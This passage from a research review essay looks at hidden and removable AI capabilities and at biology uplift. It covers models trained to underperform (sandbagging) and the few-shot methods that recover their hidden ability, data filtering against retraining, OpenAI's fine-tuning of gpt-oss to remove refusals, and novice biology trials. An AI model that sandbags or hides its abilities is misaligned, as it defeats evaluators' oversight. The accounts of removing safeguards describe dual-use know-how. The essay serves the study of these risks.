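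Demonstrations from one task helped on others less dependably than in 2024. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and one worked science question raised its score on a set of computer security puzzles by 17 points. Oak underperformed only on those puzzles, and demonstrations from other tasks did not help. A person whose expertise lies just outside the hidden area might therefore bring out a great deal or nothing, depending on how many kinds of task the model underperforms on. Training the models to stop refusing requests did not restore either one's performance, so a model that complies with every request may still be underperforming.

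Some of the gains had little to do with hiding. One honest model improved by 10 points on difficult science questions after a single example. Oak gained about 35 points on the security puzzles, although the password raised its score by only 13. A large jump after one example is good evidence that the model could do more than it had shown, but it doesn't explain why the model had scored lower before.

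Supplying answers also worked better than judging them in newer work. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that training by reward alone failed on some models built to resist it, while training on correct worked examples restored those models' abilities.

### Knowledge that nobody locked

These results may overstate how much a few examples would recover in a real case. In most of the 2024 experiments, Greenblatt and colleagues first trained a model to be good at a task and then taught it a simple rule for hiding that ability. The ability was recently learned and well practised, and the rule hiding it was rather easy to break. In two of the four main tasks, fine-tuning on a few of the weak model's answers slightly raised accuracy, which suggests that almost any change to the model can weaken such a rule.

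To test whether a more deeply trained lock would hold, researchers trained a very small model from scratch with the password rule. Unlocking it took two to four times as much data as unlocking a model locked by fine-tuning, though the amount was still small. Taylor and colleagues also warn that their locked models may be easier to restore than models that underperform in pursuit of their own goals.

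Hazardous knowledge from pretraining may be hidden in a different way. No developer is likely to have trained the model to use it well, so there may be no polished ability waiting behind the lock. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, provide some evidence on how much this matters. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it, and the information a model has about the task as

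I = C(task) − C(task | weights)

The first term is the complexity without the model, and the second is the complexity for a program that can use the model's weights. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers looked for short ones, using training examples, small changes to the weights, or prompts. The tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions. As little as 151 kilobytes, about 25,000 words of plain text, was enough to adapt some models to perform well on some of them.

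But the small amount needed depended on the model's earlier training. A model straight from pretraining could reach strong scores, but reaching its best scores typically took megabytes to gigabytes of information. After the developer's further training, the same performance took several orders of magnitude less. Critics of the idea that fine-tuning only brings out existing knowledge similarly argue that scores on many tasks keep rising through a great deal of fine-tuning. A few examples probably bring out the most in a model already trained for that kind of work.

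Models also store some facts that they can't readily retrieve. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears. The strongest models could supply 95% to 98% of the facts this way, but they failed to recall 25% to 33% when they had to answer ordinary questions without reasoning first.

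Recall was worst for obscure facts. The strongest models had stored nearly as many obscure facts as popular ones, but recall of the obscure ones was often more than 25 percentage points lower. Models also struggled when a question reversed a fact. A model may know that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to name the band when asked who played their first gig there. The models did as well on multiple-choice versions of these reversed questions as on the direct ones, so they could recognise answers they couldn't produce.

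Calderon and colleagues did not try few-shot elicitation, but their results suggest that it would help less here, because the facts aren't locked and the models already know how to answer a question. Letting the model reason first recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that it had stored but couldn't recall directly. Giving it the passage around the fact also helped. Someone who knows a subject fairly well could supply some of that context, unlike a newcomer. But the researchers used the exact text of the article, typically about 100 words, and a person writing from memory would rarely come that close to it.

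If the model never learned the subject, a few examples can teach it only what they contain and what the model can infer from related knowledge. Improving its performance further would require more teaching, because it has no other knowledge of the subject to elicit.

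## Can dangerous ability be kept out of an open-weight model, or put back?

A few examples can bring out only what a model has already learned, so the surest protection should be to keep the model from learning the dangerous subject at all. That would help most with open-weight models, because users can remove most of their other safeguards. Researchers have tried filtering hazardous material out of the training data of language models and protein models. Moonshot, a Chinese company, has tried something similar with one of the strongest open-weight models. Filtering has mostly held up better against retraining than the unlearning methods that researchers compared it with. But anyone who has the missing material can supply it, so the protection depends heavily on what an attacker knows or can find.

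### Training a model without the subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one on ordinary data and the others on data with most of the hazardous biology removed.

A program first looked for that biology by searching each document for words from a list of technical terms. About 92% of documents contained too few of them to need a closer look. For the rest, the researchers built a second check, a small language model trained partly on examples that experts had labelled. A sentence about Albert Camus would pass the first check, while advice to cover your cough to avoid spreading pathogens would go to the second and pass there. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. For most of the data, however, the researchers left out everything the word search had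 flagged, about 8% of documents, as a precaution.

They tested the models on the biology questions in WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge that Deeb and Roger also used. When the models had to complete an answer instead of picking a letter, the filtered ones did no better than guessing. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general ability.

The researchers then tried to teach the models the subject by fine-tuning them on related scientific text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps (small adjustments of the weights) and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). Safeguards added after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal computations much as RMU does. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The same fine-tuning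 did not change the filtered models' scores.

Filtering was not always the most effective protection. When the prompt contained 16 questions with their answers, the filtered models got fewer test questions right than the unprotected model, but more than the models with circuit breaking.

In a University of Oxford (2025) announcement, Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper is more careful, noting that 300 million tokens is not very much and that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) interprets the same result as the amount of training needed to undo the filter, and estimates that this much computing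 costs less than $100.

That estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable text to train on, and getting it is probably the harder part. The WMDP questions and their accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to make, and they are a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting good material could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert help, though nobody knows how good the material would have to be. Someone who can program but knows no biology would struggle to tell which documents to include. A person with part of the relevant training could probably choose some of them, so filtering seems to protect least against people who already know some of the subject.

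### Supplying what the filter left out

A much easier way to give a model missing information is to put it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues also tested this, using 1,000 new multiple-choice questions, each written from the summary of a scientific paper. An expert should be able to answer them from memory, while a layperson should find them hard without the summary and easy with it. The filtered models lacked the knowledge but did well when given the summary.

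Suppose a developer has filtered every text that gives the year the WHO was founded out of a model's training data. A user who pastes in an encyclopaedia article about the WHO will still get the right year, and can then ask how the founding fits with other events of the time.

A partially informed attacker who knows 10 of 100 dates can't use them to draw the rest out of a well-filtered model. But if the attacker can find a book with 60 of the dates, the model can help put all 60 in order, explain them and identify where two sources disagree. The model's help is therefore limited by the information the attacker can supply. Partial knowledge can still help the attacker decide which book to look for and whether to trust it, which a newcomer may not know.

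Search tools could narrow that difference. Many AI systems now search the web and read the results, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that filtering may not help much where harmful information is easy to find. It presumably helps more where the information is scattered or finding it requires knowing the right technical term.

The test may make the exception look worse than it is. Its questions were trivial for anyone who had the summary, so a person who could supply it hardly needed the model. The result shows that a filtered model can understand a passage on the forbidden subject, but not that it can combine twenty papers into a workable plan or identify what they leave out. An attacker would need help with those tasks, and a model with no background in the subject might do them badly.

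Adding circuit breaking to filtered models partly made up for this weakness, as these models resisted answering even when given the passage. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. Anyone with the skill and the data can do both with an open-weight model.

### Filtering words instead of documents

When a harmless article contains one hazardous sentence, a filter that works on whole documents must either keep the sentence or drop the entire article. Models can learn a surprising amount from such fragments. OpenAI's early model GPT-2, for example, learned some French from phrases quoted in a few of its English training documents.

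Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, a closely related subject. In one version, the model saw the medical words during training but did not learn to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced each medical word.

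They measured the effect by asking how much training an ordinary model would need to do equally well on medical text:

slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model ÷ computing an unfiltered model needs for the same medical score

In the largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, replacing the words caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for dropping whole documents. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. The slowdown grew with model size because the ordinary models improved at medicine much more than the filtered ones did.

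Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned these models, and one that had unlearned medicine through RMU, on medical text until they matched the ordinary model. For models with 1.8 billion weights, undoing the document filter took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. Retraining took 3 times as many tokens as undoing RMU if the model had seen the medical words without learning to predict them, and 13 times as many if it had never seen them.

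Filtering's advantage over unlearning widened as the models grew. Larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover under every method, relative to the computing used in pretraining, but unlearning weakened faster than filtering. RMU is an older unlearning method, and Xiao and colleagues' combination left far less to recover than RMU did, so filtering's lead over the best current unlearning is probably smaller than in these figures.

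Oddly, the document filter only slightly outperformed RMU in Rathi and Radford's study, whereas O'Brien and colleagues found filtering more than ten times as robust as other safeguards. Rathi and Radford trained the filtered model until it predicted medical text as well as the ordinary model did, while O'Brien and colleagues looked at answers to test questions. O'Brien and colleagues also filtered more cautiously, discarding much more harmless text, while Rathi and Radford tried to balance wrongly removing text against wrongly keeping it. Either difference could matter a great deal, so one filter's robustness figure is a poor guide to how robust another will be.

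Rathi and Radford added errors to their filter on purpose and found that a small increase made filtering much less effective. Even the best word-level classifier disagreed with their labels about 11% of the time. A more aggressive filter could compensate in larger models, but it somewhat weakened other abilities. Rathi and Radford also worry that the trend with size might reverse, because a sufficiently capable model could learn a subject from the few passages that slip through, or from a few that a user supplies. Their largest model was tiny next to today's leading open-weight models, which have trillions of weights, so nobody can tell yet from experiments like these whether this will happen.

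After the same refusal training, a model trained on text in which a blank marker replaced the medical words refused new medical questions about twice as often as the ordinary model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. Not knowing the subject might have been expected to make the model worse at recognising such questions, and so worse at refusing them. A developer could therefore both replace the words and train the model to refuse, although the refusal training would not last long in an open-weight model.

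### Models that work with proteins

Some biological risk may come from specialised models that don't produce sentences, such as protein language models. These learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, by predicting ones that have been hidden. Scientists use them to estimate, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein's function. Developers usually publish the weights, and those worried about misuse have mostly relied on leaving virus data out of training.

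Maiwald and colleagues, a group that included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, tested filtering by training models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on viral proteins grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved only about 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins.

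But it was not durable. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance at every model size, and the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model. That figure excludes finding the data. O'Brien and colleagues hoped this step would slow an attacker down, but most of the relevant sequences are already public. Scale AI and its research partners had earlier reported that harmful knowledge may survive filtering in the hidden layers of biological models, where common techniques can recover it.

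Recovering the ability took more training in larger models, so Maiwald and colleagues think recovery could become difficult for much larger ones. On one of the tasks, recovery also took a larger share of the original training as the models grew, the reverse of what Rathi and Radford found with text. Each model was trained only once, so this disagreement could be due to chance or to the particular model family.

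More encouragingly, when the researchers left only some kinds of virus out of the training data, the models did worse mainly on those kinds and did not readily generalize to them from the rest. An attacker would therefore need the right data as well as the model to restore the ability. However, the study measured how well models predict the properties of viral proteins, and no test yet connects such a score to the ability to cause harm.

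### Moonshot's partial removal

The studies so far used models built for the purpose. In October 2026 Moonshot reported a comparison on a model meant for real use, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has nearly three trillion weights. Moonshot had noticed the model getting better at finding and exploiting security flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the improvement to security material in two late stages of training. It removed that material before the release and kept general programming tasks.

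Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal, on its own test of turning recently disclosed flaws into working attacks. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
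| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the new model kept about 83% of its improvement over Kimi K3 (47.7 of 57.2 points).

There are at least two likely reasons the cut did so little. First, the other studies filtered pretraining data, but Moonshot built the new model on Kimi K3 and changed only the later training, so whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining remained. Second, hacking may be hard to separate from programming. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise facts because these come from a small set of documents, and they found that it did not reliably prevent behaviour such as toxic language. Exploiting a flaw takes some specialised facts, but it also takes reading code, testing ideas and persisting through failures, which a good programming model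 learns anyway.

Outside testing confirms that a lot of ability remained. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 trailed the leading US models by a wide margin in offensive cyber tasks when British and American government evaluators tested it. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that by December, K3's successor had matched a leading closed model from June on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It was the first open-weight model to do so, though neither model completed the hardest range. These tests did not include the version without the removal, so the 9.5-point difference still rests on Moonshot's own measurement. Moonshot's comparison also does not show how easily someone could train the missing ability back in.

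Moonshot's argument was about marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already use, and it did not claim that K3.1 Pro was harmless. It said that it didn't want open weights to push the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks, and that the model remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. OpenAI had made a similar argument the year before.

### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

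Developers of open-weight models had usually tested whether a model refused harmful requests before they released it. Such tests are of little use for judging a model that anyone can retrain. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers therefore tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, to estimate the worst that others could do with it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment.

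The researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good equipment for reinforcement learning, the ability to gather specialised data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker couldn't train a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of further training on an existing one. Very few people with partial training in biology fit that description, and the researchers note that even assembling some of their data probably took more expertise than a novice has. They designed the test to find an upper limit, so it is weak evidence of what a typical partially informed attacker could do.

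OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without hurting its other abilities. It then trained one version to do biology tasks with a web browser and another to solve security puzzles with a computer terminal. It compared these versions with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with its closed model o3, which it had judged to be below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

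The biology version improved substantially. On one set of long written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the experts' score of about 20%. The retrained model was worse than the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training for that task. It scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit knowledge, lower on OpenAI's other biology tests, and about the same on average across four outside tests. It was generally the best open-weight model, by a small margin.

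Wallace and colleagues say that most of the biology improvement came from the model giving answers it had previously refused to give and using the browser to find information it lacked. People with much smaller budgets could also remove the refusals and add a browser, although OpenAI trained the model to browse better, which most people could not do. The most expensive part of the attack may have added less than the cheap parts.

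The cyber version barely improved. The original model never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not uncover any hidden ability, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. No version could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures happened because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on a promising approach too soon. These problems had little to do with security, and further training on security puzzles didn't fix them.

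The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to biological risk but would not substantially advance what was possible. They had not given the rival open-weight models the same treatment, so they underestimated what those models could do. If anything, this makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which strengthens the conclusion that releasing it would add little risk.

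### What METR reviewed

Because repeating the experiment would have taken many resources, OpenAI asked outside experts to review its methods instead. One group was METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. The review led OpenAI to correct a test of laboratory procedures that had overestimated how well models did, and to run all the models again.

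That test, which involved spotting errors in procedures, mattered more than most because it was the only one of four biology tests in which the older model o3 had not already beaten the experts. METR asked what scores would make OpenAI classify a model as High. OpenAI replied that it judges all the evidence together and set thresholds in advance, but it did not share the thresholds or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore check whether gpt-oss scored below o3, but not whether o3 was far enough from danger to be a useful limit.

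METR also worked under constraints. Its recommendations had to be feasible in 14 working days, it had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its account before publication. OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to an unpublished draft, though METR says its conclusions did not change. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

### Did OpenAI's filtering do anything?

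OpenAI had also filtered the model's pretraining data for hazardous biology and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To see whether the halving had helped, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that was trained on the full datasets. The two performed about equally well in biology, although the researchers had expected o4-mini to do better.

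Cutting the data in half worked poorly here, but that is a much weaker measure than removing it. A model that sees 100 of the 200 documents containing a fact will probably still learn it. The comparison is weaker evidence about the filter for hazardous material, which OpenAI reused from an earlier model and did not test separately. OpenAI published few details of how that filter worked or how much it removed, so readers cannot compare it with the filter in *Deep Ignorance*.

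The researchers suggest a more hopeful reading, that an attacker might not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology. But if the model performs as though nothing were missing, there may be little left to put back. They also acknowledge that restoring the documents they had filtered out might improve the model further, which they did not try.

### Why the conclusion has aged

How much risk a model adds depends on what else people can download, and this has changed a great deal since August 2025. Better open-weight models than gpt-oss now exist, so withdrawing it, even if that were possible, would probably make little difference to a capable attacker.

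The finding doesn't carry over to newer models, though. In 2025, OpenAI's researchers couldn't get gpt-oss to complete any attack on their simulated networks without hints. By late 2026, an open-weight model matched Claude Mythos 5, a leading closed model from six months earlier, on three cyber ranges. The ranges are different, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the newer open-weight model is clearly more capable. There is less evidence for biology. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it was already treating one of its closed products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, and open-weight models have kept improving since then.

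Small marginal risks can also add up. If each new open-weight model scores three points higher than the previous best, every developer can truthfully report a small increase, and after ten releases the best score is 30 points higher. Wallace and colleagues warned about this themselves and urged developers to consider the absolute level of risk too.

Even the estimate for gpt-oss reflects only what the model could do with the methods tried at the time. The researchers used fairly simple tools around the model and a small amount of specialised data, and they list both as reasons they may have missed its full ability. People can keep finding better ways to use the same weights.

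Finally, someone could cause harm without having the skills or budget to retrain the model themselves. METR noted that OpenAI's assumptions left out cases such as a biology start-up retraining the model extensively for its own work and publishing the new weights. Someone with modest expertise could then download a more capable model without paying for any of the training.

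## How much does AI help people without training in biology?

A model retrained not to refuse may answer any question about biology, but a person still has to ask the questions and do the work. To measure how much the model helps, researchers run uplift trials, in which one group has an AI model and the internet, another has only the internet, and both attempt the same task. Anthropic chose the internet as the comparison because it is the easiest alternative for people to reach. Four such trials tested people with little or no training in biology, using models from 2024 and 2025, and their results appear to conflict sharply. In the largest laboratory trial, people with AI finished the work no more often than people without it, but on computer-based tasks, people with AI gave right answers more than three times as often.

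### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research non-profit, let 153 novices use a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the results. Most participants were undergraduates, half of them from biological subjects, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked.

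Participants worked alone on five tasks with low-risk materials. Three of these, the core tasks, represented the main stages of making a virus. Participants knew the goal of each task but had to work out the method and materials themselves. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether people succeeded at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

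Even those nine people hadn't shown they could carry out a real project. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and let participants do the tasks separately instead of using the product of one task in the next.

### What nine successes can show

If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, its success rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the other group's. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are about equally consistent with AI cutting a novice's chances by three quarters and with AI multiplying them by 2.6.

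Hong and colleagues recruited enough participants to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference if, as they assumed, 18.8% of people succeeded without AI and 40.4% with it. Far fewer succeeded, which left only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. So the trial is weak evidence about whether AI gave novices a modest advantage, but fairly good evidence against a very large one.

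Many people had expected AI to make a large difference. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters to predict the result before it was known. The median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 8% and 16%. The virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%, though there were only 17 of them. Perhaps they have done this work for so long that they forget how hard it was to learn.

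Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rate for each task:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 82% | 78% |
| Core task 1 | 69% | 55% |
| Core task 2 | 16% | 18% |
| Core task 3 | 18% | 12% |
| Follow-up task | 10% | 7% |

Only people who had succeeded at core task 1 could attempt core task 3, so anyone who completed tasks 2 and 3 had completed all three. If success at task 2 were unrelated to success at task 3, about two people in each group would have completed both (0.16 × 0.18 × 77 ≈ 2.2 with AI, and 0.18 × 0.12 × 76 ≈ 1.6 without). Four people with AI and five without completed both, so the same few people tended to succeed at everything. Attendance explains some of this, because the researchers counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures. The rest may come from ability or persistence,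 which would mean that it mattered a good deal who was using the AI.

### Progress short of success

The AI group did better on most of the smaller measures. Its lead on core task 1 just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), but was clearer among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (80% against 62.5%, P = 0.025). People with AI also succeeded at that task about six days earlier and in fewer attempts.

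Hong and colleagues then divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. For 21 of these steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who never starts a task fails every step in it, so a difference at the first step carries over to the later ones. The results do suggest that AI helped novices get started, which is a real obstacle for beginners working with unfamiliar materials.

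Pooling all the tasks in a statistical model, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helped at least a little. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance. Still, mid-2025 AI models probably gave novices in this laboratory a modest benefit, though possibly none.

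A much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States suggests the same. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026) describes a three-day exercise with common laboratory bacteria, attempted by ten employees with no laboratory experience. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and five had only the internet. Three of the five with AI finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference and four of the ten were going to finish anyway, at least three of those four would be in the AI group by chance about 26% of the time. The researchers didn't treat the result as proof, and their observations of what people struggled with are more useful.

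### Questions on a screen

Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran a trial that involved no lab work. In the trial, reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on eight sets of difficult biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered the shorter questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer problems, usually one each.

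AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. It multiplied the odds of a right answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), where odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones.

Four of the sets had expert scores, and novices with AI beat the experts on three. They scored 41% against the experts' 31% on a test about human pathogens, and 28% against 22% on a virology test. The experts did better on molecular biology, with 33% against 25%. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and couldn't use AI, while the novices had plenty of time. The comparison shows that a novice with a model can outscore a hurried specialist without one, but not that the novice could replace the specialist.

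Each of the ten people alternated between conditions and served as their own comparison, which removes differences in ability between the two groups. But it also means the results on six of the eight sets come from ten people. Some participants had worked on testing or prompting language models before, so a typical novice might get less help from AI.

AI made no difference on one of the long problems, where participants scored 53% with it and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave everyone the scientific paper the problem was based on, so nobody had to find it. Some models also refused parts of this problem, and the researchers accidentally left out a section of the instructions. Their explanation is still plausible, and if it's right, AI helped novices on the other problems largely by finding information that was already published.

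### Did safeguards get in the way?

The models in this study kept their ordinary safeguards, and 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of having trouble with those safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safety techniques do little to reduce such use.

That claim goes further than the evidence. The researchers looked for complaints in what participants had written, but someone who met a refusal, reworded the question and carried on might never have mentioned it. Several of the problem sets were also general biology tests, which are unlikely to trigger refusals. The finding is good evidence that safeguards did not stop novices from getting help with difficult biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses, but weaker evidence about what would happen if someone openly pursued a weapon, which nobody in the study did.

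The safety classifiers were off in the Active Site trial, so they can't be the reason so few people in the AI group succeeded.

### A plan that would have failed

Anthropic ran a test that was closer to actual misuse before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had the internet, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps a real attempt would involve.

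People with Opus 4 averaged 63% and the control group 25%, an uplift of 2.53 times. Those who used Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, averaged 42%. Every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic had decided beforehand that the risk would be acceptable at an uplift of up to 2.8, but considered 2.53 close enough to that limit to release Opus 4 under stricter protections.

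Anthropic calls trials like this a substantially weaker proxy for the real world, because a written plan leaves out practical skill, access to materials and the attacker's persistence. The need for skill and materials would make real success less likely than the scores suggest. Persistence could make it more likely, because a real attacker could revise the plan after a failed attempt, while participants have only two days to write one and can't test it.

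### Getting further and getting there

Anthropic and Active Site defined success differently, which explains much of the disagreement between their trials. Anthropic gave marks for partial progress, while Active Site counted only people who completed all three core tasks. If Anthropic had counted only complete plans that would work, both of its groups would have scored zero. Active Site's AI group would have come out ahead if partial progress had earned marks. Both results may show that AI helps novices get further but doesn't help many of them finish.

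The tasks also explain much of the difference in results. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, when a model could produce the right answer, the participant only had to copy it down. In a laboratory, novices who have the answer must still carry out a whole sequence of steps correctly, and one mistake can ruin days of work.

Both explanations fit almost any view of how dangerous the models were. It is harder to determine what stopped people in the laboratory, which matters because some obstacles will shrink as models improve and others may not.

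### Was it the hands or the advice?

The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, such as recognizing healthy cells by sight or knowing how gently to handle them. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) asks whether AI lowers this barrier at all or only helps with knowledge that people could already write down.

Participants' experiences give this view some support. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. At Los Alamos, researchers first tried a version of ChatGPT that could take in video and sound, but it repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. Professional scientists seem to run into a similar limit. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific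 research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps less in the laboratory.

However, one finding from the Active Site trial fits the explanation badly. Core task 1 was supposed to be the one that depended on tacit knowledge, but 55% of the people without AI completed it. Revill and Jefferson had argued that information technology was already partly eroding the need for tacit knowledge, and free videos of almost every laboratory technique are an obvious way for that to happen.

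The other finding came in November 2026, when researchers at SecureBio and the think tank RAND went back through the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined one of the harder tasks, which began with choices that people could make entirely on a computer. In the AI group, 60 people got as far as requesting materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. But many had requested several options, including the right one, and then used a wrong one. By their last attempt in the laboratory, only 29 had an approach that could have worked. Only 12 of the 56 succeeded, so poor laboratory technique could explain fewer of the failures than the original count suggested.

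Among those 29, the success rate was 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). Of the 48 people who failed, 31 had already made a mistake that manual skill could not have fixed. The models had often given them wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that some of these people might have failed at the bench anyway, so the manual success rate among everyone who tried could have been at most 41%.

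How long the trial's reassuring result will last depends heavily on how much bad advice held novices back. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, newer models should help novices more, even if they are no better at teaching hands-on skills. The reanalysis doesn't show how much more, because better advice would only have given more novices a workable approach to try in the lab, and most of those who had one still failed there.

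### What the model knows and what the user gets

The reanalysis also found that mid-2025 models performed much worse when people asked poor questions. A trial therefore measures both how good the model is and how well people use it. METR, where one of the Active Site trial's authors works, makes this point in its lessons from the trial.

In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, the best model working alone outscored novices using models on most of the tests where a comparison was possible. It scored 49% in molecular biology, compared with 25% for the novices with AI. On a general test of laboratory knowledge, it scored 61%, compared with 42%.

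Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. A novice accepts 70 of its answers and replaces the other 30 with their own, without knowing which are wrong. Of the 70 accepted answers, 42 are right, and if the novice's own answers are right one time in twenty, the other 30 add about 1.5. The novice scores 43.5, when copying every answer would have scored 60. Someone who knows enough to recognise half of the model's 40 mistakes and correct half of those would score 70.

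Zhang and colleagues' participants behaved rather like the novice in the example. About 83% of those with AI tried to verify the models' output, and those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Participants were often wrong even when they said they were 100% sure. In those cases, people with AI were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for people without it.

The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many subjects, on which people with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. This could mean that going back and forth with a model helps on more open questions. But the result is weak evidence, because a few participants found the full text of some questions online and the researchers stopped that part of the study early.

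In the laboratory, the participants who used AI most were not detectably more successful at core task 1, the only task with enough successes to check. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but four in ten never uploaded an image, although a photograph seems an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with an experiment. Those who uploaded more images weren't more successful either. Everyone had received four hours of training in using AI, which evidently wasn't enough to teach them to get what they needed from it.

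Hong and colleagues suggest that experts would have got more out of the same models because they have better judgement, some of which a partially informed attacker would share. But their trial included no experts, so it could not test this.

### People who already know some biology

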